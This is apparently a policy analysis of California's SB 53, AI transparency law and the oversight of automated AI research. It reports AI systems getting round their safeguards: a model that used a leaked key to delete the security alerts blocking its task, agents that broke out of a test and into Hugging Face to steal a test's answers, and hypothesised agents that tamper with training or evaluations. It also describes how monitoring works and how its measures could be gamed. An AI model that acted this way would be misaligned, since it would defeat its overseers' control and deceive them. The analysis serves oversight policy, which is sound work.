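The details matter more than the scores. In one simulated attack, the model had to avoid setting off security alerts, but it set off too many and the test software stopped it from finishing. It then found a key exposed by mistake in a log, used it to enter the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI fixed the flaw, the model kept trying similar tricks without success.

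Five months later, two other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A careful reader of the February card could have asked whether OpenAI's test environments were secure enough for models that looked for flaws in them, though nobody could have predicted this incident from the card.

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to disclose these details, because it calls only for summaries of assessments and their results. A company could report that its model "crossed the high threshold for cybersecurity" without mentioning the deleted alerts. The act encourages but does not require developers to match the industry's best practice. Much of the card's value as a warning therefore came from details that OpenAI chose to include beyond the minimum.

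Thresholds are also less precise than they sound. OpenAI had no definite evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex belonged in its "High" category for cybersecurity, but put it there because it could not rule out that it did. The tests had large gaps; for instance, the simulated networks had no active defenders. The category therefore reflects the company's judgment of the evidence, and readers need the test results to make their own.

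### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

Within five days of the release, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own safety framework and therefore SB 53. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) described the case as a possible first test of the act.

The dispute is about a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In the row for High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that a model works against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging research. The neighbouring column describes the risk that a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which the framework defines as the ability to carry out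 a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project argued that the High rating triggered the safeguards. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In the system card, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions. It told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

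The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The safeguards column limits the duty to large-scale internal deployment. If autonomy were also a limit, a reader would expect the column to mention it, and it doesn't. The framework also separately requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in any category, so on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity row would mostly repeat that requirement. OpenAI's reading does fit the stated purpose of the safeguards, since a model that can't act for long on its own is less likely to succeed at sabotage.

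Even on OpenAI's reading, its conclusion depended on a correct assessment of the model's autonomy. The company had no robust test for autonomy and relied on proxies and its experts' judgement. The security company Irregular provided some support for OpenAI's conclusion when it found that the model solved none of its challenges that required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. But the system card also reported signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model make progress after tens of hours of work. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work.

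OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It assumed that the model had High cybersecurity capability when it couldn't rule that out, but assumed that the model did not have High autonomy capability even though it couldn't measure autonomy well.

OpenAI did not claim to have the disputed safeguards anyway, and it conceded in the card that its monitoring would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal deployment. The main questions for a court would therefore have been what the framework meant and whether the model was autonomous.

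No court is publicly known to have ruled on the dispute. The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, mentioned no enforcement action when the dispute resumed in July. By then the Hugging Face break-in had weakened OpenAI's position on its newer models, because those models had reportedly worked independently for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now.

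The break-in also started an argument about whether the models had reached "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the framework's top category. OpenAI had promised to halt further development of any model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Several experts thought the models met this definition. Johnston agreed that they seemed to, but saw room for dispute over whether the flaws they used were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this but promised a technical report.

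On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also expanded real-time monitoring of its models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the system stops the process. According to OpenAI, the monitoring increases the computing power needed for the monitored work by about 20%. Despite its headline, the article describes no formal finding that a model had reached the Critical threshold.

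Disclosure left time to respond in this case. OpenAI disclosed the gap in its monitoring in February, and a small outside group noticed the problem almost at once, about five months before the break-in. But the public saw no official response in those months, and OpenAI announced stronger monitoring only after the break-in. The delay was not due to a lack of information, though earlier safeguards might not have prevented the break-in, since different models were involved.

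### What happens when a company weakens its framework

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time without approval, but the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The act does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one, or specify which version binds the developer between the change and its publication. Johnston described the law's minimum requirements as very low, since a developer adopts a plan of its choice, changes it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it.

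Public criticism is then the main restraint, as it was before the law. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, in a revision announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The justification the law requires gives critics something specific to attack, but a company willing to accept bad publicity can still go ahead.

A company can also weaken a framework without amending it. In its note on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI left the text of the Preparedness Framework unchanged but explained that the text committed it to less than many readers had thought. If such a note counts as a material modification, the company has to publish a revised framework, but if it counts as a clarification, the company can settle doubtful cases in its own favour after the fact.

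A third option is for a company to keep its demanding promises in a document that the law does not enforce. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would use a new compliance framework for SB 53 and that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI (2026) made a similar division on May 28, when it published the Frontier Governance Framework and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In February, Nolan had called the Preparedness Framework's commitments legally binding, and OpenAI's reported defence was about what the commitments meant, not their legal status. By July, Nolan was calling that framework voluntary.

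The Frontier Governance Framework describes its top tier of cyber capability in almost the same words as the Critical category, but it does not commit OpenAI to halting development when a model reaches that tier. Nor does it require particular safeguards for any tier. OpenAI will choose measures suited to the model, and may approve continued development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. If the models that broke into Hugging Face were Critical, continuing to develop them would therefore have violated the voluntary document but perhaps not the binding Frontier Governance Framework.

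Companies have an understandable reason to write this way, since lawyers will prefer promises that are hard to breach if a breach can lead to a lawsuit. Enforcement may thus make frameworks both more reliable and less informative. The voluntary documents are still partly covered by the law, because the ban on false statements applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company could face a penalty for claiming to follow a voluntary pause while secretly carrying on, but not for openly abandoning the pause.

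The voluntary frameworks were not very strict either. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) reached the conclusion in their title by examining what the framework requires, as opposed to what it encourages or allows. The framework leaves final decisions to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject the safety group's recommendations. Other companies have been accused of ignoring their own policies. Drew made that accusation against Elon Musk's AI company in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, at about the time Newsom signed SB 53 and before the act could apply.

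After the Hugging Face break-in, Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether "anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Newsom's office replied that the law was designed to be updated as threats change. Outsiders can check whether a company's framework exists and covers the ten items, but it is much harder for them to check whether the company follows it.

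### Measuring openness across companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-based project, is the longest-running measurement of developers' openness. It gives companies one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy, such as disclosing the wages they pay to people who prepare training data.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Researchers searched for public information |
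| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same indicators, but companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Revised indicators |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that much of the improvement came from information that companies disclosed during the scoring, covering an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Companies evidently revealed more because they were asked directly and expected a public score, so the averages do not show a simple rise and fall.

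*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concluded that this progress had deteriorated. The new edition added indicators on data acquisition, use and monitoring, and assessed companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford (2025) reported that, among companies in both editions, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Those drops can't be due to the new companies, but the new indicators may account for some of them. The scores are good evidence that companies were still far from open in 2025, but weaker evidence of how much their behaviour had changed since 2024.

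The index scores also provide little evidence about SB 53, which took effect the month after the 2025 edition appeared. Even perfect compliance might not raise the average much, because companies were most secretive about matters such as training data and computing power, which SB 53 does not require them to disclose. A developer could score badly on the index despite publishing excellent tests for dangerous capabilities, or score well by being open about wages and data while testing very little.

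How much a company discloses seems to depend partly on who its customers are. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned on average about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models. This may be because business customers ask harder questions before they buy. If so, the market produces some openness without a law, but there is no reason to expect it to produce the information a government would need about a catastrophic risk.

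### The free-speech objection

A law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks and model reports compels speech, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to do that. How strictly a court examines a disclosure law depends on the kind of speech involved.

The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that clients might still owe court costs. Under this test, a state may require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. Several appeals courts have since accepted other purposes, such as protecting health.

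Courts apply an intermediate test to other commercial speech, which requires the state to show that its rule directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. If a law compels noncommercial speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling interest and must tailor the law narrowly to it.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) shows how a transparency law can fail. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, ruled that this requirement was probably unconstitutional. The court reasoned that the reports were not commercial speech, because they did not advertise or sell anything, and that they forced companies to take positions on politically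 contentious categories. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce that part of the law.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also in 2024, the same court objected to requiring companies to write reports on the risk that children would see harmful material online. The case is closer to SB 53 because it concerned a company's assessment of risk and its plans to reduce that risk.

A challenger could ask a court to apply strict scrutiny because a safety framework is not an advertisement. The state would answer that SB 53 concerns the dangers of a company's own product, such as help with a biological weapon, rather than the company's opinion of what other people may lawfully say. That difference is substantial, but the answer is stronger for facts such as test results than for a statement that a risk is acceptable, which is partly opinion. California also lets each developer choose its own thresholds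 and wording. This makes frameworks harder to compare, but it helps the state's case because the companies in *X Corp.* had to report on categories that the state had chosen.

The current test case concerns a different law, AB 2013. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of the data used to develop them. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, xAI sued to block the law under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. Under the Fifth, xAI argues that forcing it to disclose trade secrets takes its property without compensation.

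In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's lawsuit against it continued. PPC Land reports that he found xAI could sue because the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but considered the company's property claim too abstract. xAI had to show that the particular information it would have to disclose was a trade secret. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

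Judge Bernal declined to block California's training data disclosure law, but he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). That fell short of the likelihood of success required for a preliminary injunction, though xAI could still win with better evidence.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the case was still pending when outside groups filed briefs on July 22, 2026. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported greater transparency, arguing that large technology companies control access to information about how their systems work. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined, also backed California.

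The court's reasoning will matter more to SB 53 than the result. If the court struck down AB 2013 only because it exposed trade secrets, SB 53 would be fairly safe, since it lets developers redact trade secrets. If the court instead held that strict scrutiny applies whenever a state makes a company describe its technology outside an advertisement, the requirements to publish frameworks and model reports would be at risk too. That ruling would bind courts in California but not in New York or Illinois, which are in other federal circuits.

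## Reporting on training, internal use and automated AI research

A developer publishes a model report when it releases a model, but it may have learned of a danger weeks or months earlier. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company restricted a model called Astra to more secure research environments on August 7 because of preliminary evidence that it might have Critical cyberattack capability. OpenAI released Astra in September. The company described the evidence voluntarily, but a law that relied on model reports would have let it withhold that evidence until the release.

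Models can also do harm before release. Thieves can copy the weights from a company's servers, and an agent can break out of a test, as OpenAI's models did in July. Staff can use an unreleased model to build its successor, so a flaw in one model may affect the next. A company doesn't have to publish a model report on a model it never releases.

### What developers can report before and during training

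Under Belfield's proposal, companies would report a large training run's dates, computing power, data, expected capability and testers before starting it. Developers can state the planned computing power fairly accurately because they have to reserve thousands of chips, but they know some of the other details much less well.

A model's abilities are harder to forecast than its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Developers can predict loss because it falls smoothly as computing power increases. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. A regulator should therefore treat an early forecast of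 dangerous abilities as weak evidence.

Test results during training can correct an earlier forecast of a model's capabilities. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and can test each one. If an early checkpoint scores high, the finished model will probably be at least as capable. A low score is less informative and not very reassuring, because later training may bring out abilities that the checkpoint lacks.

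Developers can also report how they protect model weights and the training process. Such reports are most useful early on, because nobody can take back a stolen copy of the weights.

Most of this information should go to a regulator in confidence, because details of security measures could help thieves and early test scores could help rivals. Outside testers mainly need the dates and the expected capability so they can have staff ready. The public could receive much less, perhaps only a notice that a training run above a certain size has begun.

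The EU's AI Act already requires providers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25-operation threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their computing power in advance, this duty can apply before training ends.

### The federal reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

The United States briefly had a broader reporting duty. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful general-purpose models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information.

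Companies had to report:

- planned and current training runs
- how they protected the training process from attack
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them
- the results of tests for dangerous abilities

The initial threshold was 10^26 operations, which California later adopted, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second also had to report each cluster's location and computing power. A cluster of that size running at full speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days, so the government would have known about any site that could train a covered model quickly.

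In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel these reports. In September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to notify it every quarter of any covered activity planned for the next six months, and to answer its questions within 30 days. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The reports were confidential, so there is little public evidence of whether they were useful.

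SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but not the duty to report training plans. A company that starts a run above the threshold becomes a frontier developer under the act but does not have to tell the state that the run has begun. However, a governor cannot end SB 53 by executive order, the way Trump ended the federal duty.

### California's summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless a developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing.

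This wording gives developers a lot of discretion. They summarise the assessments they have made, so a developer that assesses internal risk rarely or narrowly has little to send. A developer's safety framework must describe how it assesses this risk, which makes it awkward to make no assessments, but the act sets no minimum for them. The act also doesn't define a "reasonable" schedule.

A lot can change between quarterly summaries. The share of Anthropic's AI research work that AI "leads" rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. An office that received quarterly summaries might have received only one or two during the rise, and one that received annual summaries could have learned of it only after it was over. Even a summary delivered on time would not have to mention the share, because the reporting duty covers catastrophic risk, not how the company does its research.

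### How much AI research is automated

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached this point. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argue that the danger starts earlier.

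They argue that a company may give research work to an agent with goals its developers did not intend, because developers cannot reliably detect such goals. This is partly because models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. The agent could tamper with the training of the next model, or with the tests meant to catch the problem. The next model would have the same unintended goals and be more capable. People would be less likely to notice, since they would rely on other agents to check and summarise the work.

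The claim that an agent could pass a hidden goal to its successor is the most speculative part of the argument. Pistillo and colleagues cite the 2026 break-ins as evidence that agents act against their developers' intentions, but they cite no case of an agent passing on a hidden goal. Still, outsiders can hardly estimate how likely this is without knowing what work companies give to agents and who checks it.

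The report divides the handover to AI into work, review and decisions. Pistillo and colleagues judge that companies have almost finished handing over the work. In November, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

OpenAI's figures fit this judgment less well. Its *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. This is rapid progress, but agents still fail at more than half of the tasks in both ranges, which leaves plenty of work for people.

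Decisions are the least automated component. People still set the main research directions and decide whether to release a model. The rise to 26% at Anthropic doesn't show that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents, although Pistillo and colleagues interpret it that way in their summary. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains, AI "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. An agent could lead all the programming at Anthropic in this sense without making any release decisions.

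They also write that companies expect to complete the handover, leaving no people involved, in 2027 or 2028. One of their two sources is OpenAI's September post, but in it OpenAI aims to have, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that works "under human supervision".

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the index that produced the 26% figure. The company collected about 15,000 research tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). AI "leads" the work at level 4. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI does large pieces under close human direction, and none was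 at level 5.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. An average can also hide the most important cases. Suppose a company has 100 equally large lines of research. An AI-led share of 26% could mean that agents lead about a quarter of the tasks in every line, or that they lead every task in 26 lines and none in the other 74. In the second case, the company already has research projects that run almost without people. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the level for each type of task and to identify any line of research that AI leads throughout.

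### Human review and the backlog problem

The claim that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity is based on disclosures by two companies. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and escalated alerts from about 1,000 of them to staff. If the total was between 10 million and 100 million, that is between 0.001% and 0.01% of sessions.

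The share at Anthropic is even smaller. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them, according to Raj in *AI is now building AI*. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so there must be 50 to 100 million a week, and people review at most one in a million.

These figures cover only dedicated safety review. Engineers also look at the code and results that their agents produce. A low percentage is not necessarily bad, because most agent activity is routine, and a monitor that always picked out the right 50 transcripts would need few human readers. But the percentage does not measure what matters most, which is how many serious problems are in the transcripts that nobody reads.

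Pistillo and colleagues also consider an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 human reviews a week, the backlog would take

*5,000 ÷ 50 = 100 weeks*

to clear, or nearly two years. It could take even longer, because ordinary cases would keep arriving. If staff can review *c* cases a week and *r* ordinary ones arrive, a backlog of *B* takes *B*/(*c* − *r*) weeks. With both *c* and *r* at 50, it never clears. If the company raised its capacity to 500 a week, it would need about 11 weeks.

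However, Anthropic's monitors already raise 100,000 flags a week, and automated filters pass only one in 2,000 of them to a person. Another 5,000 flags of the usual kind would add two or three human reviews. The example describes a crisis only if most of the 5,000 are serious enough to need human review. The fifty cases that Anthropic escalates in a normal week may also be well below what its staff could manage in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up, but are unsure whether that would be enough.

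One proposal is to measure the total time from an agent's action to the flag, then to human review, and then to a fix. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. About nine-tenths of the delay came after human review began. If the company had reported only the time from flag to review, it would have appeared to respond within three minutes.

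Fast reporting doesn't help with problems that the monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues suggest estimating how many there are by planting flaws in agents' work, such as hidden backdoors in code, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the staff. American airport security does something similar by adding images of fake weapons to screeners' X-ray feeds.

The test needs a fair number of planted flaws. If a company plants 50 and catches them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6% (at 95% confidence). If it plants 300 and catches them all, the upper limit is about 1%. The test probably also makes the company's review look better than it is, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test. Apollo has run tests like this on Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors, so it has some interest in seeing them required. Neither company has published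 a comparable test of its human reviewers.

### Seven measures and how to game them

Pistillo and colleagues propose seven measures, all of which can be gamed. Two are planted flaws and time to fix, and the other five concern decisions.

| Measure | How to obtain it | How a company could improve the figure without becoming safer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed flaws | Share of planted flaws that get past monitors and people | Plant obvious flaws |
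| Time to fix | Time from an agent's action to a human fix | Set monitors to flag fewer problems |
| Automation level | Rating from 0 to 5 for each type of task | Add a trivial human step |
| Agents' resources | Computing power that agents can use without approval, and their access to training runs and tests | Approve large budgets in advance |
| Reserved decisions | List of decisions that only people may authorise | Describe the decisions vaguely |
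| Human judgement | Share of planted bad proposals that people reject | Make the bad proposals easy to spot |
| Breached limits | Description of each case in which an agent made a reserved decision | Search less thoroughly for breaches |

Several measures together are harder to game than one. A company that set its monitors to flag fewer problems would shorten its time to fix them, but would also miss more planted flaws. Having an outside tester choose those flaws would remove another way to game the measures.

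The measure of human judgement is included because a person can approve a decision without really making it. In 86% of cases in a trial at Anthropic, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been assigned to favour. How worrying this is depends on how often they would have chosen it without the agent. But it suggests that a list of decisions reserved for humans is not enough if staff routinely accept what agents recommend.

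In March, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) had proposed a broader set of measures in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, including how researchers divide their time and the share of research spending that goes on capital, such as chips, instead of labour. Chan and colleagues would test oversight by directing an AI to sabotage experiments and checking whether the safeguards in everyday use caught it, an approach similar to Apollo's planted flaws.

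They also ask whether automation speeds up AI capabilities more than safety research, a question Apollo's seven measures don't cover. Anthropic's closest measure is the share of its AI research computing power that goes to safety. In one week of July, safety received about 6% of that computing power, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. The company warns that safety work often needs less computing power than training does. The figure also depends on what the company counts as safety. METR planned to check it, but the check was dropped partway through METR's assessment.

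### What makes a measure a good warning sign

A warning sign has to keep changing as the danger grows. The share of code that AI writes is now a poor warning sign because it is already above 90% and can rise little further. Yet the last few percentage points of automation may matter most. If AI does a share *p* of research work almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole process runs 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast as before. This is a simple case of Amdahl's law, a rule about computer speed that Pistillo and colleagues apply to research.

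| Share automated | Maximum speed-up |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Raising the automated share of work from 90% to 99% would look like a small change on a chart, but it would raise the maximum speedup from tenfold to a hundredfold. Research would speed up by much less, because experiments also need computing power and writing code is only part of the job. A better measure of late-stage automation would therefore track the work that people still do, including how often agents need their help. From January to July, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

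AI agents' success rates depend on which tasks staff delegate to them. OpenAI warned that changes in these tasks may explain part of the rise in its agents' success rate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026). Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If a company delegated only these two kinds of task and raised the share of monitoring from 20% to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Regulators should ask for results on a fixed mix of tasks as well as the overall rate.

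Small changes in definition also make figures hard to compare. In September, OpenAI reported 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Infobae gives the November figure as 5.7 for each researcher per *calendar* day. If researchers work five days in seven, that is about 8 per human workday, so comparing 5.7 with 3.1 would understate the growth. Pistillo and colleagues describe the 5.7 figure both as per workday and as per calendar day.

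Figures for a single model can mislead too. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power going to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. By OpenAI's percentages, the total fell by only about 2%. A regulator that watched only Astra might have thought the company had slowed down sharply.

Even an accurate measure of researchers' productivity would not show how fast AI is improving. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It interprets Anthropic's estimate as a gain of about 40 times and guesses that about 5 times would be enough. If two informed groups differ by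 a factor of eight, regulators should not infer the pace of progress from productivity alone. They can instead measure what new models can do, as METR did at Anthropic.

Pachocki wants developers to compare progress using perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token, or piece of text. On OpenAI's main test data, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. Unlike most benchmarks, perplexity remains useful after models pass a particular exam.

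Perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and scores depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He also notes that OpenAI's figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, although later stages of training had made GPT-5.2 far more capable. Perplexity would therefore have given almost no warning of that progress.

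Someone also has to decide what level of these measures is dangerous. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed thresholds at which their measures would trigger limits, and that Chan and colleagues don't set a clear one either. Proposed caps on automated AI research would need such thresholds, and so would milder responses such as sending in outside testers. It would be better to set the thresholds in advance, since a company that sees its figures first can more easily find a reason to call the latest one acceptable.

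### The House bill on self-improving AI

Companies publish these figures voluntarily. OpenAI has called for a legal requirement that developers publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. In November, California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state require companies to report automation levels.

In Congress, Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, have proposed the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. They announced it on August 29, 2026, according to MeriTalk. In a press release from his office, Whitesides said that Washington was "essentially flying blind" on how fast machines were taking over AI development. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists the bill, H.R. 10180, as introduced. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

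The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to assess trends in AI's ability to do AI research. The bill would also change the agreements under which developers let NIST test frontier models before release. NIST could sign one only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI to develop the model. The disclosure could include measures the developer already keeps, an estimate of how much the AI did without human review, and the method behind that estimate. NIST would also have to test whether the model could do AI research autonomously.

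The estimate of unreviewed work would be especially useful because the companies' published figures mostly describe how much work AI does, not how much of it people check. Providing existing measures would take developers little effort, but the request gives them a reason not to keep measures that could embarrass them.

The bill's main weakness is that it creates no general duty to report. It applies only to developers that sign a testing agreement. A developer that disliked the questions could decline to sign, and NIST would then lose its chance to test the model under the agreement. The bill also ties disclosure to pre-release evaluation, so it could miss models that a company intends to keep for internal use.

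## Incident reporting and the AI agent break-ins of 2026

Developers use incident reports to tell regulators that something has gone wrong, ideally soon enough to stop it from happening again. Their frameworks, model reports and internal-use summaries instead describe what they plan, measure or expect. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's incident-reporting duty had been in force for six months, yet a state official concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. That conclusion rests on a definition that California, New York and Illinois share.

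### What counts as an incident

AGORA's copy of SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a frontier developer must report:

1. Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
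4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois use the same four kinds. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the act Illinois's governor signed on July 6 kept the wording.

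Deception of the developer is the only incident that must be reported even if it causes no harm. A developer would not have to report the theft of even the most dangerous model's weights until the theft injured someone. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is also very high, at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* raises it slightly by not counting a fall in a company's share value as damage.

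There is an odd gap between these kinds of incident. If a model gave someone expert help with a poison and ten people died, the developer would probably not have to tell any of the three states. The developer would not have lost control of the model, nobody would have gained unauthorized access to the weights, and ten deaths are too few to count as a catastrophe.

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its result: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), adds serious cybersecurity breaches. These include cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, whether by an outsider or the model itself, and they count even if nobody is hurt.

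| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A thief copies the weights and nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 5 days |
| A model attacks another company's computers, with little damage | Report only if the model also deceived its developer and the other conditions hold | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious |
| A user makes a poison with a model's help and kills ten people | Probably no report | Report within 10 days |
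| A model seriously and irreversibly disrupts a power grid | Report if loss of control causes injury, or if the harm is catastrophic | Report within 2 days |
| A model deceives its developer during internal work, with no outside harm | Report if this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No matching category |

The state laws are broader than the EU code only in the last row. A model that hides its behaviour from its developer may be an early sign of a much worse problem, but the EU code sets no deadline for reporting it unless it leads to one of the listed harms.

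### Deadlines

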